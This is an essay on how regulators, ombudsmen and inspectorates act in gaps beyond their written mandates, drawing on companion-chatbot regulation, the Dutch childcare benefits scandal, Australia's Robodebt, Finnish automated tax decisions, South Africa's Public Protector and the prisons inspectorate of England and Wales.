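# Oversight bodies that act on values beyond their written mandate, and the lessons for AI supervisors

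## What a mandate is, and what it means to act beyond it

Oversight bodies, such as regulators, ombudsmen and inspectorates, are public bodies that check the conduct of others. A law usually sets out what each body checks and what it may do about the problems it finds. Most eventually encounter harmful conduct that no rule forbids. Some leave it alone because nobody gave them the job of dealing with it, while others act anyway on the basis of a value such as fairness, dignity or equality. They face this choice more often with artificial intelligence, because companies release new kinds of product faster than legislatures write rules for them.

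Companion chatbots are one such product. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, defines them as AI that companies design and market to offer emotional support or social interaction. Suppose one exchanges messages every evening with a lonely man of fifty. It tells him that it missed him and, when he wants to stop, that it will be sad without him. After some months he no longer calls his friends. Has the company broken a rule?

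In China it probably has. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that a regulation in force since 15 July 2026 bars providers from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age, and that the United States has no comparable statute for adults. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws and finds that all of them require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for suicidal users. The limits on emotional manipulation and dependency mostly protect minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a New York law of 28 October 2026 also focuses on minors, restricting twelve categories of companion features for users under 18.

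Europe is in a similar position. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid chatbot features "likely to create emotional dependencies", but only in systems accessible to minors. The EU's existing AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, also judges existing EU regulation insufficient for AI companions. So if the man lives in California or Belgium, his case falls into a gap, meaning a harm or practice that no specific rule covers.

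JCOTS found documented cases of harm to both adults and minors, but little proof that particular design features cause such harm across a population. An oversight body that intervened would be acting without a rule and on incomplete evidence.

### The bodies, their powers and their mandates

A regulator supervises a market or an activity. It typically grants licences, investigates firms and fines them, and sometimes writes detailed rules. An inspectorate inspects schools, hospitals or factories against a standard and publishes the results. Many inspectorates can also order an improvement or a closure. An ombudsman takes complaints from the public about public authorities and looks for maladministration, which is bad conduct, including conduct that breaks no law. Ombudsmen can usually investigate and make recommendations but not issue binding orders.

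A consumer regulator might come across the lonely man if he pays for the app, a health inspectorate if his care home gave him the chatbot, and an ombudsman if the city council offers it to residents who live alone. Each of the three would then be an AI supervisor, a public authority that oversees AI systems or the companies that make or use them.

What each could do for him depends on its mandate, the tasks and powers that a law or founding document gives it. The powers do not always match the tasks, and the mandates of neighbouring bodies can leave gaps between them. De Vries (2019), in *Toezicht in het publieke belang* ("Supervision in the public interest"), gives an example from Dutch health care. Two oversight bodies kept receiving reports of financial constructions that drained money from care and got round a ban on profits. The health inspectorate could act only if the safety or quality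 of care was at risk, and the Dutch Healthcare Authority could act only against false billing. Much of the conduct involved neither, so in March 2019 the two bodies issued a public warning and asked for more powers. The industry associations replied that they feared more bureaucracy.

A specific rule names the conduct that it requires or forbids. For example, a Washington State Senate bill lists chatbot tactics to keep away from minors, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. A developer can check a product against that list line by line. A general clause forbids or requires conduct in broad terms, such as "unfair", and leaves the oversight body to work out what falls under it.

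A value here means a reason for calling conduct good or bad that holds whether or not any law mentions it. Most people wouldn't need to look up the law before objecting to a company profiting from the man's isolation. De Vries draws on the Harvard scholar Malcolm Sparrow, who urges oversight bodies to go after harmful conduct as well as illegal conduct. She writes that with luck the two overlap, but far more often they do not.

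### Four grounds for acting in a gap

The simplest case is a supervisor with a general clause in its statute. Consumer authorities in the EU, for example, enforce a ban on unfair commercial practices. One of them could decide that it is unfair for a chatbot to plead with a lonely customer to stay, because this distorts his choices. The clause does not mention emotional dependence, but the legislature chose a broad word so that the authority could apply it to practices nobody had foreseen. The authority would be acting on a value while staying within its written mandate. De Vries considers it the great advantage of such clauses that the company can go to court, where a judge has the last word.

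Even a general clause has limits, though. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would turn the unfairness ban into a directly applicable regulation and reword its test for vulnerable consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, compares the two versions of the test. The current one refers to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new one would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement might well qualify. Ordinary loneliness is a harder case, because it is common and many lonely people's judgment is unimpaired.

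A supervisor without a suitable clause may turn to the purpose of its statute, though this helps more under some statutes than others. De Vries compares two Dutch authorities. The law behind the financial markets authority, the AFM, states an aim for supervising conduct that includes the careful treatment of clients. The law behind the nuclear safety authority mostly refers to its assigned tasks and the rules it must enforce. When the AFM meets something new, it can at least argue from its stated aim.

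A regulator might license online health services under a law "to protect the wellbeing of users" and require, as a condition of the chatbot's licence, that the product encourage heavy users to keep up their human contacts. The law doesn't mention dependence, but the regulator is using a power it has for an end that the law names. This stretches the mandate modestly. Claiming a power to ban the chatbot outright because a ban would also serve wellbeing would stretch it much further, since almost anything can be said to serve wellbeing. Often no one knows whether such a reading stays within the mandate until a court rules on it.

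Further from its written mandate, a supervisor may rely on a constitution or a human rights treaty that its statute does not mention. One such text is New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith, in *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*, describe how the Privy Council, then the country's highest court, declared that the Treaty was not part of New Zealand law. But Parliament later put deliberately imprecise language into section 9 of the State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986, and the courts worked out its implications case by case. Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith treat Māori rights under the Treaty as part of the constitution's fabric, and they do not accept democratic accountability as the only measure of whether public power is legitimate.

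For the chatbot, the argument would be that exploiting a lonely person violates human dignity, which many constitutions protect, so the supervisor must stop it. This goes beyond the written mandate. It also faces a practical difficulty, because constitutions and human rights treaties mainly bind the state, and the chatbot's maker is a private company. Such laws can more easily require a supervisor to use an existing power in a certain way than give it a new one.

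That leaves the supervisor with no legal power over the conduct, though it can still investigate, report and persuade. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came close to this position in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions. The FTC has a statutory power to demand such information, but a study order cannot forbid anything. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

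Persuasion worked better in a case where small Dutch businesses had lost money on derivatives bought from their banks. The banks first reviewed their own files, but this did not resolve the problem. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, then advised the finance minister to appoint a committee of experts. The committee drew up a uniform compensation scheme, and the banks voluntarily agreed to pay.

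A firm may not feel free to refuse an informal request from the supervisor it depends on for its licence. De Vries quotes a former chairman of the Dutch banking association, who said that when a supervisor leaves a bank free to choose, the bank hears that it can do as it likes, if it dares. He was talking about general clauses, but she applies the point to informal pressure too. She also notes that no court reviews what the supervisor did, because it used no legal instrument. A chatbot company that received a friendly letter about lonely users could be in the same position.

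Only some of these responses take a supervisor beyond its written mandate. A supervisor stays within its mandate when it applies a general clause, but goes beyond it by relying on a constitution that the mandate doesn't mention. An argument from purpose may be within the mandate or beyond it. Reporting and persuading go beyond the mandate when the body takes up a subject that nobody assigned to it, but not when reporting is itself the task. Dutch law, for example, requires the education inspectorate to publish a yearly report on the state of education. The inspectorate therefore needed no special ground to use the report in 2018 to warn that children of less educated parents were getting lower recommendations for secondary school.

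### Enforcement discretion, delegated rules and illegality

People sometimes call all of this "discretion", which blurs some important differences. Kalderimis and colleagues define discretion as a regulator's freedom to act on its own judgment, including the choice of whether to use a power at all. The everyday form is enforcement discretion, which means choosing which breaches to pursue. For example, an attorney general might sue one chatbot company for failing to disclose that its product is an AI, but let a smaller one off with a warning for the same breach. A specific rule already covers both companies, so there is no gap.

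In delegated rule-making, the legislature gives another body the job of writing rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points to an example in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would let the Commission add manipulative designs to a blacklist without new legislation. If the Commission blacklisted chatbots that plead with users to stay, it would be filling a gap with a power that the legislature gave it for that purpose. People could still dispute how much the legislature may delegate, because EU law reserves the essential elements of an act to the legislature.

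Colorado is taking a milder approach. Its chatbot law requires "reasonable measures" against responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence. In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules on what counts as reasonable, such as how well a company tests and monitors its product. Tobey and colleagues note that the statute did not require the attorney general to write any rules. However, the proposed rules explain a duty that the legislature had already created.

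Illegality is a separate matter. An act is ultra vires when it lies outside the powers that the law gives, and a court can set it aside. If a consumer authority that may only issue fines orders the chatbot off the market, the order is ultra vires, however badly the man has been treated and however good the authority's motives. The doctrine assumes that public bodies have no powers of their own. Kalderimis and colleagues write that in New Zealand nearly all of these bodies' powers come from Parliament. They also cite the English judge Lord Bingham, who accepted that officials need discretion, but not so much that it could become arbitrary.

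A supervisor can act beyond its written mandate without acting ultra vires (outside its legal powers). A supervisor that relies on a statute's purpose or on a constitution is claiming that the law allows its action. If a court agrees, the action was lawful all along, even though no one could have known that from the statute's text alone.

### Why AI produces so many gaps

Part of the answer is that technology can outrun both regulation and the research on which regulation might rest, which JCOTS calls the "pacing problem". In the EU, for example, a 2024 Commission review found that consumer law was failing to keep up with addictive design, among other things. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, both proposed in the autumn of 2026, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their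 operative provisions. The Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply only twelve months after it enters into force.

Passing laws faster would not solve everything, because the technology is also hard to describe in advance. Developers do not know exactly how a chatbot will answer a given prompt, and they do not control what people use it for. People can come to confide in a writing assistant, and JCOTS concluded that it makes little sense for policy to separate "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for company. A rule that names a product category will therefore miss some of the products that cause the harm.

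Rules that name forbidden content also miss harm that builds up across many messages. Each message in the man's conversations might pass any filter. Roeingh makes this point about children, for whom the harm may lie in a pattern that develops over weeks or months of innocent-looking exchanges. China had the same problem before its 2026 regulation. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the country's earlier AI rules dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave only limited guidance on human-like chatbots.

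### Three tests

A good result does not show that a supervisor was right to act in a gap in its mandate, because it might use the same freedom for a worse purpose next time. Three further tests help in judging whether the supervisor was right.

The first test is whether the action survived legal challenge. This works well for fines and orders but poorly for reports and informal pressure, which may never reach a court, so the absence of a challenge does not mean that a warning passed the test.

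Another question is whether people accepted the action as legitimate, meaning they believed the body had the right to take it. The legislature, the public and the regulated firms may disagree. Some critics of the Dutch oversight bodies hold that only politicians may define the public interest, while others blamed the Dutch central bank for keeping too strictly to its legal powers during the financial crisis.

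The last test is whether the supervisor resisted regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of those it regulates. The risk is clear with chatbots because the companies hold the usage data and the safety tests, and a supervisor that can only persuade has to ask them for both.

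## Ombudsmen and conduct that is lawful but wrong

An ombudsman can criticise lawful conduct within its written mandate, because its task is to find maladministration, which can be lawful. But the term does not define bad conduct, so the ombudsman has to choose the standards, and the authorities it criticises can fairly ask where those standards come from.

### Maladministration in the European Union

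The European Ombudsman, which opened in 1995, investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions such as the Commission. Tsadiras (2015), in *Maladministration and life beyond legality*, notes that neither the EU treaty nor the Ombudsman's statute defines the term. The first Ombudsman initially gave a list of examples, including negligence, unfairness and avoidable delay. When the European Parliament asked for a clearer definition in 1997, he replied that maladministration occurs when a public body fails to follow "a rule or principle which is binding upon it", and that his first task was to check whether the body had acted lawfully.

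Although the definition sounds purely legal, it did not say what kind of rules it meant. Dimitrakopoulos (2009), a Greek judge who had worked as a legal adviser in the Ombudsman's office, points out in *Is an Illegal Community Act Necessarily an Instance of Maladministration* that this left open how maladministration relates to illegality. The second Ombudsman answered that good administration also requires things like courtesy, which the law may not demand. In a later case the European Ombudsman explained that institutions must act reasonably and proportionately as well as lawfully, so a finding of maladministration does not mean that a court could penalise the conduct.

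Tsadiras describes the result as two layers. The lower layer is binding law, which the EU courts also apply. The Ombudsman must leave a matter alone while a court is dealing with it. The upper layer contains principles of proper conduct that only the Ombudsman applies. For example, in a case no court would hear, the Ombudsman found that, as a matter of courtesy, the Commission should have told a man who sent his request to the wrong department where to send it.

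The "life beyond legality" in Tsadiras's title refers to this upper layer. Tsadiras thinks the Ombudsman's work there has done a lot of good, making the EU's recruitment competitions more transparent and giving people who report breaches of EU law by member states a larger part in the procedure. The Ombudsman achieved this without binding powers. He first seeks a friendly settlement. If that fails, he can criticise the institution or make a recommendation, to which it has three months to respond. In serious cases he can report to the European Parliament. Tsadiras writes that the institutions usually accept the Ombudsman's conclusions.

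An obvious objection is that the standards the European Ombudsman applies beyond the law have no clear source. Their main text is the European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, which the Ombudsman drafted and then used to judge EU institutions. Parliament approved the code by resolution in 2001, which gave it some democratic backing but no legal force. The standards have also varied with the person in office. *Freedom of Information in the EU in the midst of Legal Rules* (Dragos and Neamtu, 2017) reports that the first Ombudsman, Jacob Söderman, initially ran the office rather like a substitute court. His successor, Nikiforos Diamandouros, wanted institutions to be "service-minded", and the third, Emily O'Reilly, opened many more investigations into systemic problems on her own initiative.

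The Ombudsman does not review political decisions, but it is not always clear which decisions are political. Dimitrakopoulos reports that the Ombudsman would not examine how a parliamentary committee handled petitions, because he considered this political work. When someone complained that the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, was legislating in closed meetings, the Council said that this was political too. The Ombudsman took the case anyway, reasoning that the complaint was about public access to the meetings and not the legislation itself. Parliament later endorsed his report.

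Dragos and Neamtu tried to measure how far the Ombudsman creates new norms. They read just over 600 decisions and 18 own-initiative inquiries from 2010 to 2017, all about access to documents, the most common subject of inquiries. They placed the decisions on a scale from strict application of the law to the creation of new principles. They admit they had hoped to find that the Ombudsman was a creator of norms, but they concluded that it was not truly one.

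Most of the decisions rested on principles of good administration. These principles were rarely new, since they were already in the code or the case law, and the Ombudsman mainly explained what they required in a particular case. For instance, EU law gives people a right to documents, and the Ombudsman held that the result of an ordinary database search counts as a document. About one in five decisions added general advice for the future. A few recurring principles were missing from the code, such as a duty to reconsider a refused request once the reason for refusing it no longer applies.

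One case in the study shows what an ombudsman can do with this freedom. A man wanted to see a letter that the European Central Bank had allegedly sent to the Spanish authorities, mainly to find out whether it hinted at a change to Spain's constitution. The Ombudsman read the letter and accepted that the bank could keep it secret. He then asked the bank's president for permission to tell the man that the letter contained no such hint. The president agreed, and the man was satisfied.

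The study weakens the fear that an ombudsman with a wide standard will make up rules. But it covers only one field, where a regulation and a large body of case law had already settled many of the questions. Dragos and Neamtu also found some decisions of the kind critics worry about, in which the Ombudsman wrote that "the principles of good governance" required something but did not name a principle. They call this practice questionable because it gives institutions little help in complying.

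### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Access to documents rarely ruins anyone. The Dutch childcare benefits case is a much harder test of what a wide standard can do.

Dutch parents who work or study can receive a childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits branch pays it in advance, and parents must later be able to prove how many hours of care they used, what it cost and that they paid every invoice. In 2012 and 2013 the authority received indications of possible fraud involving childminders. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), an investigation for the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, describes what followed (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017).

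Inspectors visited twenty childminders unannounced in November 2013 and examined the books of their agency in May 2014. They found gaps in the records but reached no conclusion about any family's right to the benefit. On 9 July 2014 the authority nevertheless decided to stop the benefit from 1 September for all of the approximately 232 families who used the agency. It asked them for evidence only after that. It later told the Ombudsman that it had not asked sooner because parents might have used the time to "create" the documents.

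Many families could not pay for childcare without the benefit. Some took their children out, while others ran up debts with the agency and hoped for a quick decision. The authority then treated their unpaid invoices as a reason to refuse them the benefit for the whole year, so it demanded back what it had paid from January to August. Its letters did not say which documents were missing. If parents tried to apply again from 1 September, the computer system rejected the application. The authority said afterwards that an application from 2 September would have worked, but that it had chosen not to tell them.

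The parents lodged 390 objections. The authority missed the legal deadline in 160 cases, by an average of eighteen months. It upheld 51% of the objections it had decided by November 2016.

A lawyer for some of the parents complained to the National Ombudsman in February 2016, and the Ombudsman published his report on 9 August 2017. Part of the report is about whether the authority acted lawfully. The law required the authority, in order, to ask for evidence, send a reminder, suspend payment if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that the parent had no right to it. The authority had instead ended the benefit first, and had skipped the reminder and the suspension.

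The Ombudsman also found that the authority had broken two standards of propriety. One was promptness, and the other was fair play, which requires an authority to be open with people and to tell them what they can do to defend their position. He also found that the harm to honest parents was out of all proportion to the aim of preventing wrongful payments, and that the authority could have achieved it by milder means. In a report the year before, he had criticised a similar overreaction, which made 3,745 families wait three to six months for another benefit in 2015.

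He recommended that the authority follow the statutory procedure and play fair, tell people exactly which documents were missing, and apologise to the parents and offer them something for their suffering. He also recommended that within three months it review the rejected objections and pending appeals in light of a recent ruling. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, had condemned the procedure in one parent's case.

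The tax authority, the Belastingdienst (2017), replied in November. Its director-general agreed that it had gone too far in fighting abuse and had paid too little attention to the parents. But he said it already followed the first recommendation, because in July 2016 it had stopped ending benefits during an investigation. It would apologise to parents individually while handling their cases. Anyone who believed they had suffered damage could file a claim.

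A second letter, from the Belastingdienst (2018) in February, showed how little this meant in practice. The authority had refused all three claims for damages it had received. It had reviewed 55 closed files and changed its decision in five. It would still not accept partial payment of the childcare costs, because it considered this contrary to the law and to settled case law, including the ruling of March 2017. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked which part of that ruling led to this conclusion. The letter's figures on objections should also have caused alarm. Of the 221 parents to whom the authority had denied the benefit for 2014, 166 had objected, and 108 of those had since won back all or part of it.

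Officials had considered sending letters of apology to 153 parents. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017) is an internal memo about the plan, written a month after the Ombudsman's report. According to the memo, a carefully worded apology carried little legal risk. The greater concern was that the media would treat it as an admission of guilt and that this would create a moral claim to compensation. The memo also advised against telling parents that they could claim damages, since this might raise hopes that the authority would not fulfil. The authority later decided against a letter to all the parents.

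Until October 2019, the Council of State accepted what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, under which a parent who had failed to pay part of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. On 23 October it changed course and allowed the tax authority to consider individual circumstances. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2019), the junior minister responsible for the authority, told parliament that the judges had cited the many cases before them and the reports of several bodies, including the National Ombudsman. He also accepted an independent advisory committee's finding that the authority had shown "institutional bias" against the parents. He called the stopping of the benefits unlawful and promised compensation. By 24 December, 280 of 287 parents had received it.

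In the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. In 2004 the Council of State, in its separate role as adviser on legislation, had suggested a hardship clause for unforeseen cases. The government refused, arguing that the benefits office had to work like a machine and exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament accepted this. A second, larger parliamentary inquiry followed in 2024. A year later a member of the Tweede Kamer summarized its main message as a warning that another such scandal could happen tomorrow.

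### What the wider standard found, and what it missed

The dates only partly support the claim, for which the 2017 report is sometimes cited as proof, that an ombudsman who looks beyond the law sees injustice before the courts do. The Council of State had found fault with the stopping of the benefits five months earlier, using ordinary law. The Tweede Kamer committee found that a legal adviser inside the tax authority had also written a memo in March 2017 recommending compensation for the parents, that the managers had declined, and that the memo became public only in the autumn of 2020.

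The Ombudsman raised the problem of proportionality before the courts did. In August 2017 he wrote that the harm to the parents was out of proportion to the aim, while the Council of State still held that the all-or-nothing approach did not need to pass a proportionality test. The judges changed their position 26 months later and cited his work. The committee found that the law had never required the strict reading, which the courts had accepted as lawful for years. A body that is free to ask whether the outcome is fair has an advantage in such cases.

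But he did not use that freedom to challenge the all-or-nothing approach itself. The report treated full payment of the invoices as a condition for the benefit, and its fourth recommendation covered only parents who had supplied all the required evidence. The report also did not examine the use of nationality in selecting people for checks, which the Dutch data protection authority later investigated. It dealt with a single agency, although the Ombudsman warned that he had seen the same pattern before, so ministry officials could treat the affair as an isolated case that they had already solved. The junior minister for social affairs who took over childcare two months later told the committee that she had not known what was in the report.

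The parents got little from the report at first. The committee lists the failure to act on the report's recommendation about compensation among the moments when ministers and senior officials could have chosen differently. Even though the statute required the authority to give people a second chance to send in documents, it at first changed its practice only in fraud investigations and intensive checks. It extended the change more widely in 2020, after media reports and further questions from the Ombudsman. The state secretary finally moved towards compensation in June 2019, after questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed how weak the original suspicion had been.

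### Robodebt: fairness without legality

In the same year, an Australian ombudsman made roughly the opposite mistake. The scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for welfare overpayments by comparing yearly income figures from the tax office with the income people had reported each fortnight. If someone did not supply payslips, the system could spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights. If a student lived on benefits from July to December and then earned A$26,000 from January to June, the system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those before she had a job, and would calculate a debt. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

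The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after many complaints and published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* in April 2017. The report makes many sensible criticisms of the scheme's fairness. The letters were unclear, the department gave vulnerable people too little help, and it expected recipients to find payslips that could be years old. The Ombudsman recommended improvements on each point, but he accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and he did not say whether the law allowed the department to average people's income in this way.

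In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the judge said the state had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined how the Ombudsman's office had missed this. The social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators about the scheme. It also criticised the office for leaving the question of legality out of its published report, although the question had come up during the investigation, and for accepting wording proposed by the department under investigation. Ministers and officials then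 pointed to the report as evidence that the scheme was sound. The commission recommended that departments have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

The Ombudsman could have addressed the point, because his statute let him report on conduct that appeared to be contrary to law as well as conduct that was unreasonable or unjust. He used only the second part of that mandate. An ombudsman who can write about fairness can find it easier to recommend clearer letters than to tell a government that its programme has no legal basis. The report was not binding, but it did some harm by making the scheme look respectable for more than two years.

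### Finland: a legal challenge to automated tax decisions

Dragos and Neamtu place the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman, along with Sweden's, in a first generation of ombudsmen whose main standard is legality, and the Dutch ombudsman in a second generation that checks for good administration. First-generation ombudsmen might cope worse with a new technology, because they have to find a legal norm before they can object.

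In November 2019 a Finnish Deputy Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, decided a case about the tax administration, which was making many decisions without any human involvement. Taxpayers had complained about errors. No specific rule prohibited automated decisions, and Sakslin could have just recommended better service and clearer letters. Instead she assessed the practice against the constitution, which requires public power to be based on an Act of Parliament and makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do. She concluded that the tax administration had no adequate legal basis for its automated decisions and that it was unclear which official was responsible for them. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had been raising similar concerns about government bills.

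Sakslin could not annul the tax decisions, but the government prepared general legislation, which took effect in May 2023. A Finnish authority may now automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case judgement, and only with rules that people have written in advance. This excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. The authority must name those responsible and tell people that the decision was automated. A person who disagrees must generally be able to have the decision reconsidered free of charge.

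Like the other ombudsmen in this section, Sakslin acted where the law left a gap, but she relied on a constitution rather than on fairness alone. That made it harder for the government to reply that it had improved its procedures. It also limited what she could achieve, because a constitutional demand for legislation can leave its content to Parliament. A statute that clearly authorized all-or-nothing recovery of benefits might have met her objection and still ruined Dutch families.

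Finland also had a legislature that was willing to act. The Dutch Ombudsman's finding that the tax authority had ignored a statutory procedure was as much a legal finding as Sakslin's, but it did not get his recommendation on compensation carried out any sooner. The comparison therefore does not show that findings about legality always work better than findings about propriety, though Robodebt shows the danger of looking at propriety alone.

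### South Africa: when the findings bind

None of the ombudsmen discussed so far could make an authority comply with their findings. South Africa's Public Protector has a similar task, to investigate improper conduct in state affairs, but the constitution also gives it the power to "take appropriate remedial action". For years it was unclear whether this action was binding.

A dispute over President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla settled whether remedies ordered by South Africa's Public Protector can be binding. In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported that the state had paid for features unrelated to security, including a swimming pool, a cattle kraal and a chicken run. She required Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost. He did not, and the National Assembly passed a resolution absolving him. In March 2016, in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National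 Assembly*, the Constitutional Court held unanimously that the Public Protector's remedial action can be binding. Anyone who disagrees with it must ask a court to set it aside and may not ignore it. Zuma then repaid about 7.8 million rand, the amount set by the treasury.

A president would be very unlikely to repay that money because of a recommendation alone. The Dutch parents would also have been better off with a finding that the tax authority had to obey or challenge in court.

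Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, soon showed the risks of the same power. In June 2017 she reported on financial help that South Africa's central bank, the Reserve Bank, had given to a failing commercial bank decades earlier. She ordered steps to recover over a billion rand from Absa, which had taken over the failing bank. She also instructed the chair of a parliamentary committee to start the process of amending the constitution. The Reserve Bank's primary object under the constitution was to protect the value of the currency in the interest of balanced and sustainable growth. Mkhwebane supplied new wording that mentioned the socio-economic wellbeing of citizens instead.

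A complaint about an old rescue does not give an ombudsman the right to decide for the whole country whether a central bank should care more about wellbeing, even though people can reasonably argue that it should. The Reserve Bank went to court, and within two months the High Court set aside the instruction to amend the constitution. By then Mkhwebane had conceded that the instruction could not stand. In February 2018 the High Court also set aside the order to recover the money from Absa, and it made her pay part of the Reserve Bank's legal costs herself.

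The Constitutional Court's judgment of July 2019, *Public Protector v South African Reserve Bank*, was about those personal costs, since the Reserve Bank's mandate was no longer in dispute. A majority upheld the order, finding that Mkhwebane had acted in bad faith and had not been honest about her investigation, including her meetings with the presidency. The chief justice dissented and warned that personal costs could deter a constitutional watchdog from doing its work. The National Assembly removed Mkhwebane from office in 2023.

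There is a good argument that a wide standard is tolerable only when the findings do not bind. If an authority may reject a finding, it matters less that the ombudsman drafted the standard himself, because an unconvincing finding will have little effect. Once the finding binds, the ombudsman's idea of propriety works like a law that the people concerned could not have read beforehand.

The cases do not fit this neatly, though. The Robodebt report was not binding, yet it helped keep an unlawful scheme going. The Dutch report was mostly right, but parents waited more than two years because the authority was free to refuse. In South Africa, the binding power produced one good result and one very bad attempt, which a court stopped before Parliament had to act on it.

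The two South African remedies also differed in scope, which has little to do with the width of the standard. Madonsela applied a broad idea of impropriety but only required one man to repay the cost of particular benefits he had received. Mkhwebane tried to rewrite another institution's mandate. A wide standard can therefore be acceptable in a binding decision if the remedy stays within the case and the losing side can quickly get a court to review both the finding and the remedy. In the Reserve Bank case, the High Court could consider only whether the Public Protector had the power to order the change, and leave open whether the central bank ought to serve citizens' wellbeing.

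## Inspectorates that write their own standards

An inspectorate visits a prison or a school without waiting for a complaint, so it has to know beforehand what it is looking for, whereas an ombudsman can decide what went wrong after someone complains. The inspectorate's statute often names the subject of the inspection but leaves open what counts as good, so the inspectorate writes its own criteria. Once it publishes them, managers read them before the inspectors arrive, inspectors grade each institution against them, and journalists and ministers compare the grades. An institution that wants to avoid a bad report will follow the criteria even though no legislature voted on them.

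An inspectorate's freedom to write its own standards matters more when failing them has serious consequences. The prisons inspectorate in England and Wales can only report its findings. A bad report from the Dutch Inspectorate of Education can cost a school part of its funding or lead a minister to demand a new board, and schools have fought several of these decisions in court.

### The prisons inspectorate and its Expectations

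The Prison Act 1952 requires a chief inspector to inspect prisons in England and Wales and report to the responsible minister, in particular on prisoners' treatment and living conditions. The Act does not define good treatment. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons has done that itself in *Expectations*, a set of criteria it first published in the early 2000s and has revised several times. The inspectorate draws on international human rights standards, such as the United Nations' Mandela Rules and the Council of Europe's European Prison Rules, rather than measuring prisons against the prison service's own rules and instructions.

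The criteria fall under four tests of a "healthy prison", which go back to the inspectorate's 1999 report on suicide in prisons. Inspectors ask whether prisoners are safe, whether staff respect their dignity, whether they can do something useful with their time, and whether the prison prepares them for release. Each criterion describes a result for prisoners and lists indicators, which are signs that the prison is achieving it. A governor who achieves the result another way can still get a good grade. The inspectors usually arrive unannounced, survey prisoners, talk to staff and read records. They then grade the prison on each test, from poor to good.

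These criteria differ from the prison service's own rules on cell-sharing, for example. The service can certify a cell built for one man as fit for two, so a governor who puts two men in it is following the rules. Inspectors still criticise the practice, especially when the men have to eat next to a badly screened toilet.

Human rights texts do not settle every question, though. The inspectorate has long looked for prisoners to have ten hours a day out of their cells. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has suggested eight or more for people awaiting trial, and the Mandela Rules set no general figure. The inspectorate chose ten hours itself, and a reasonable person could choose a different figure.

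Inspectors judged prisons by such values before writing them down. In the late 1980s many prisoners had no toilet in their cells, so they used a bucket at night and emptied it in the morning. No prison rule forbade this. Stephen Tumim, then chief inspector, campaigned against the practice as degrading, and it officially ended in England and Wales in 1996. It was 2004 before a Scottish court held that similar conditions had violated a prisoner's human rights.

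The inspectorate can't order a prison to do anything, but since 2017 it has had a stronger way of reporting, called an urgent notification. If inspectors find a prison in a very bad state, the chief inspector writes a public letter to the justice secretary, who must reply in public within 28 days. Within days of such a letter about Birmingham prison in August 2018, the government took over the running of the prison from the security company G4S. The letters do not always have a lasting effect. Exeter, Bristol and Bedford prisons each received a second one about four or five years after the first.

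Ordinary recommendations have done worse. When inspectors returned to Liverpool prison in 2017, they found rats, cockroaches and broken windows, and the prison had fully carried out only about a quarter of their previous recommendations. The chief inspector's annual report for 2016–17 was the first to record more recommendations not achieved than fully achieved. Newer counts are hard to compare with these because inspectors have since replaced long lists of recommendations with a short list of concerns. They also return to some of the worst prisons to check on progress, which at least makes it harder for a minister to accept a report and forget it.

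### The Dutch duty to promote citizenship

Dutch schools have had a statutory duty to promote citizenship since 2006. The original duty required schools to assume that pupils grow up in a pluralist society, to promote active citizenship and social integration, and to acquaint pupils with their peers' backgrounds and cultures. The legislature wanted schools to be able to meet this duty in many ways. The Dutch constitution protects the freedom to found and run schools on a religious or philosophical basis, and the state funds them on the same terms as public schools.

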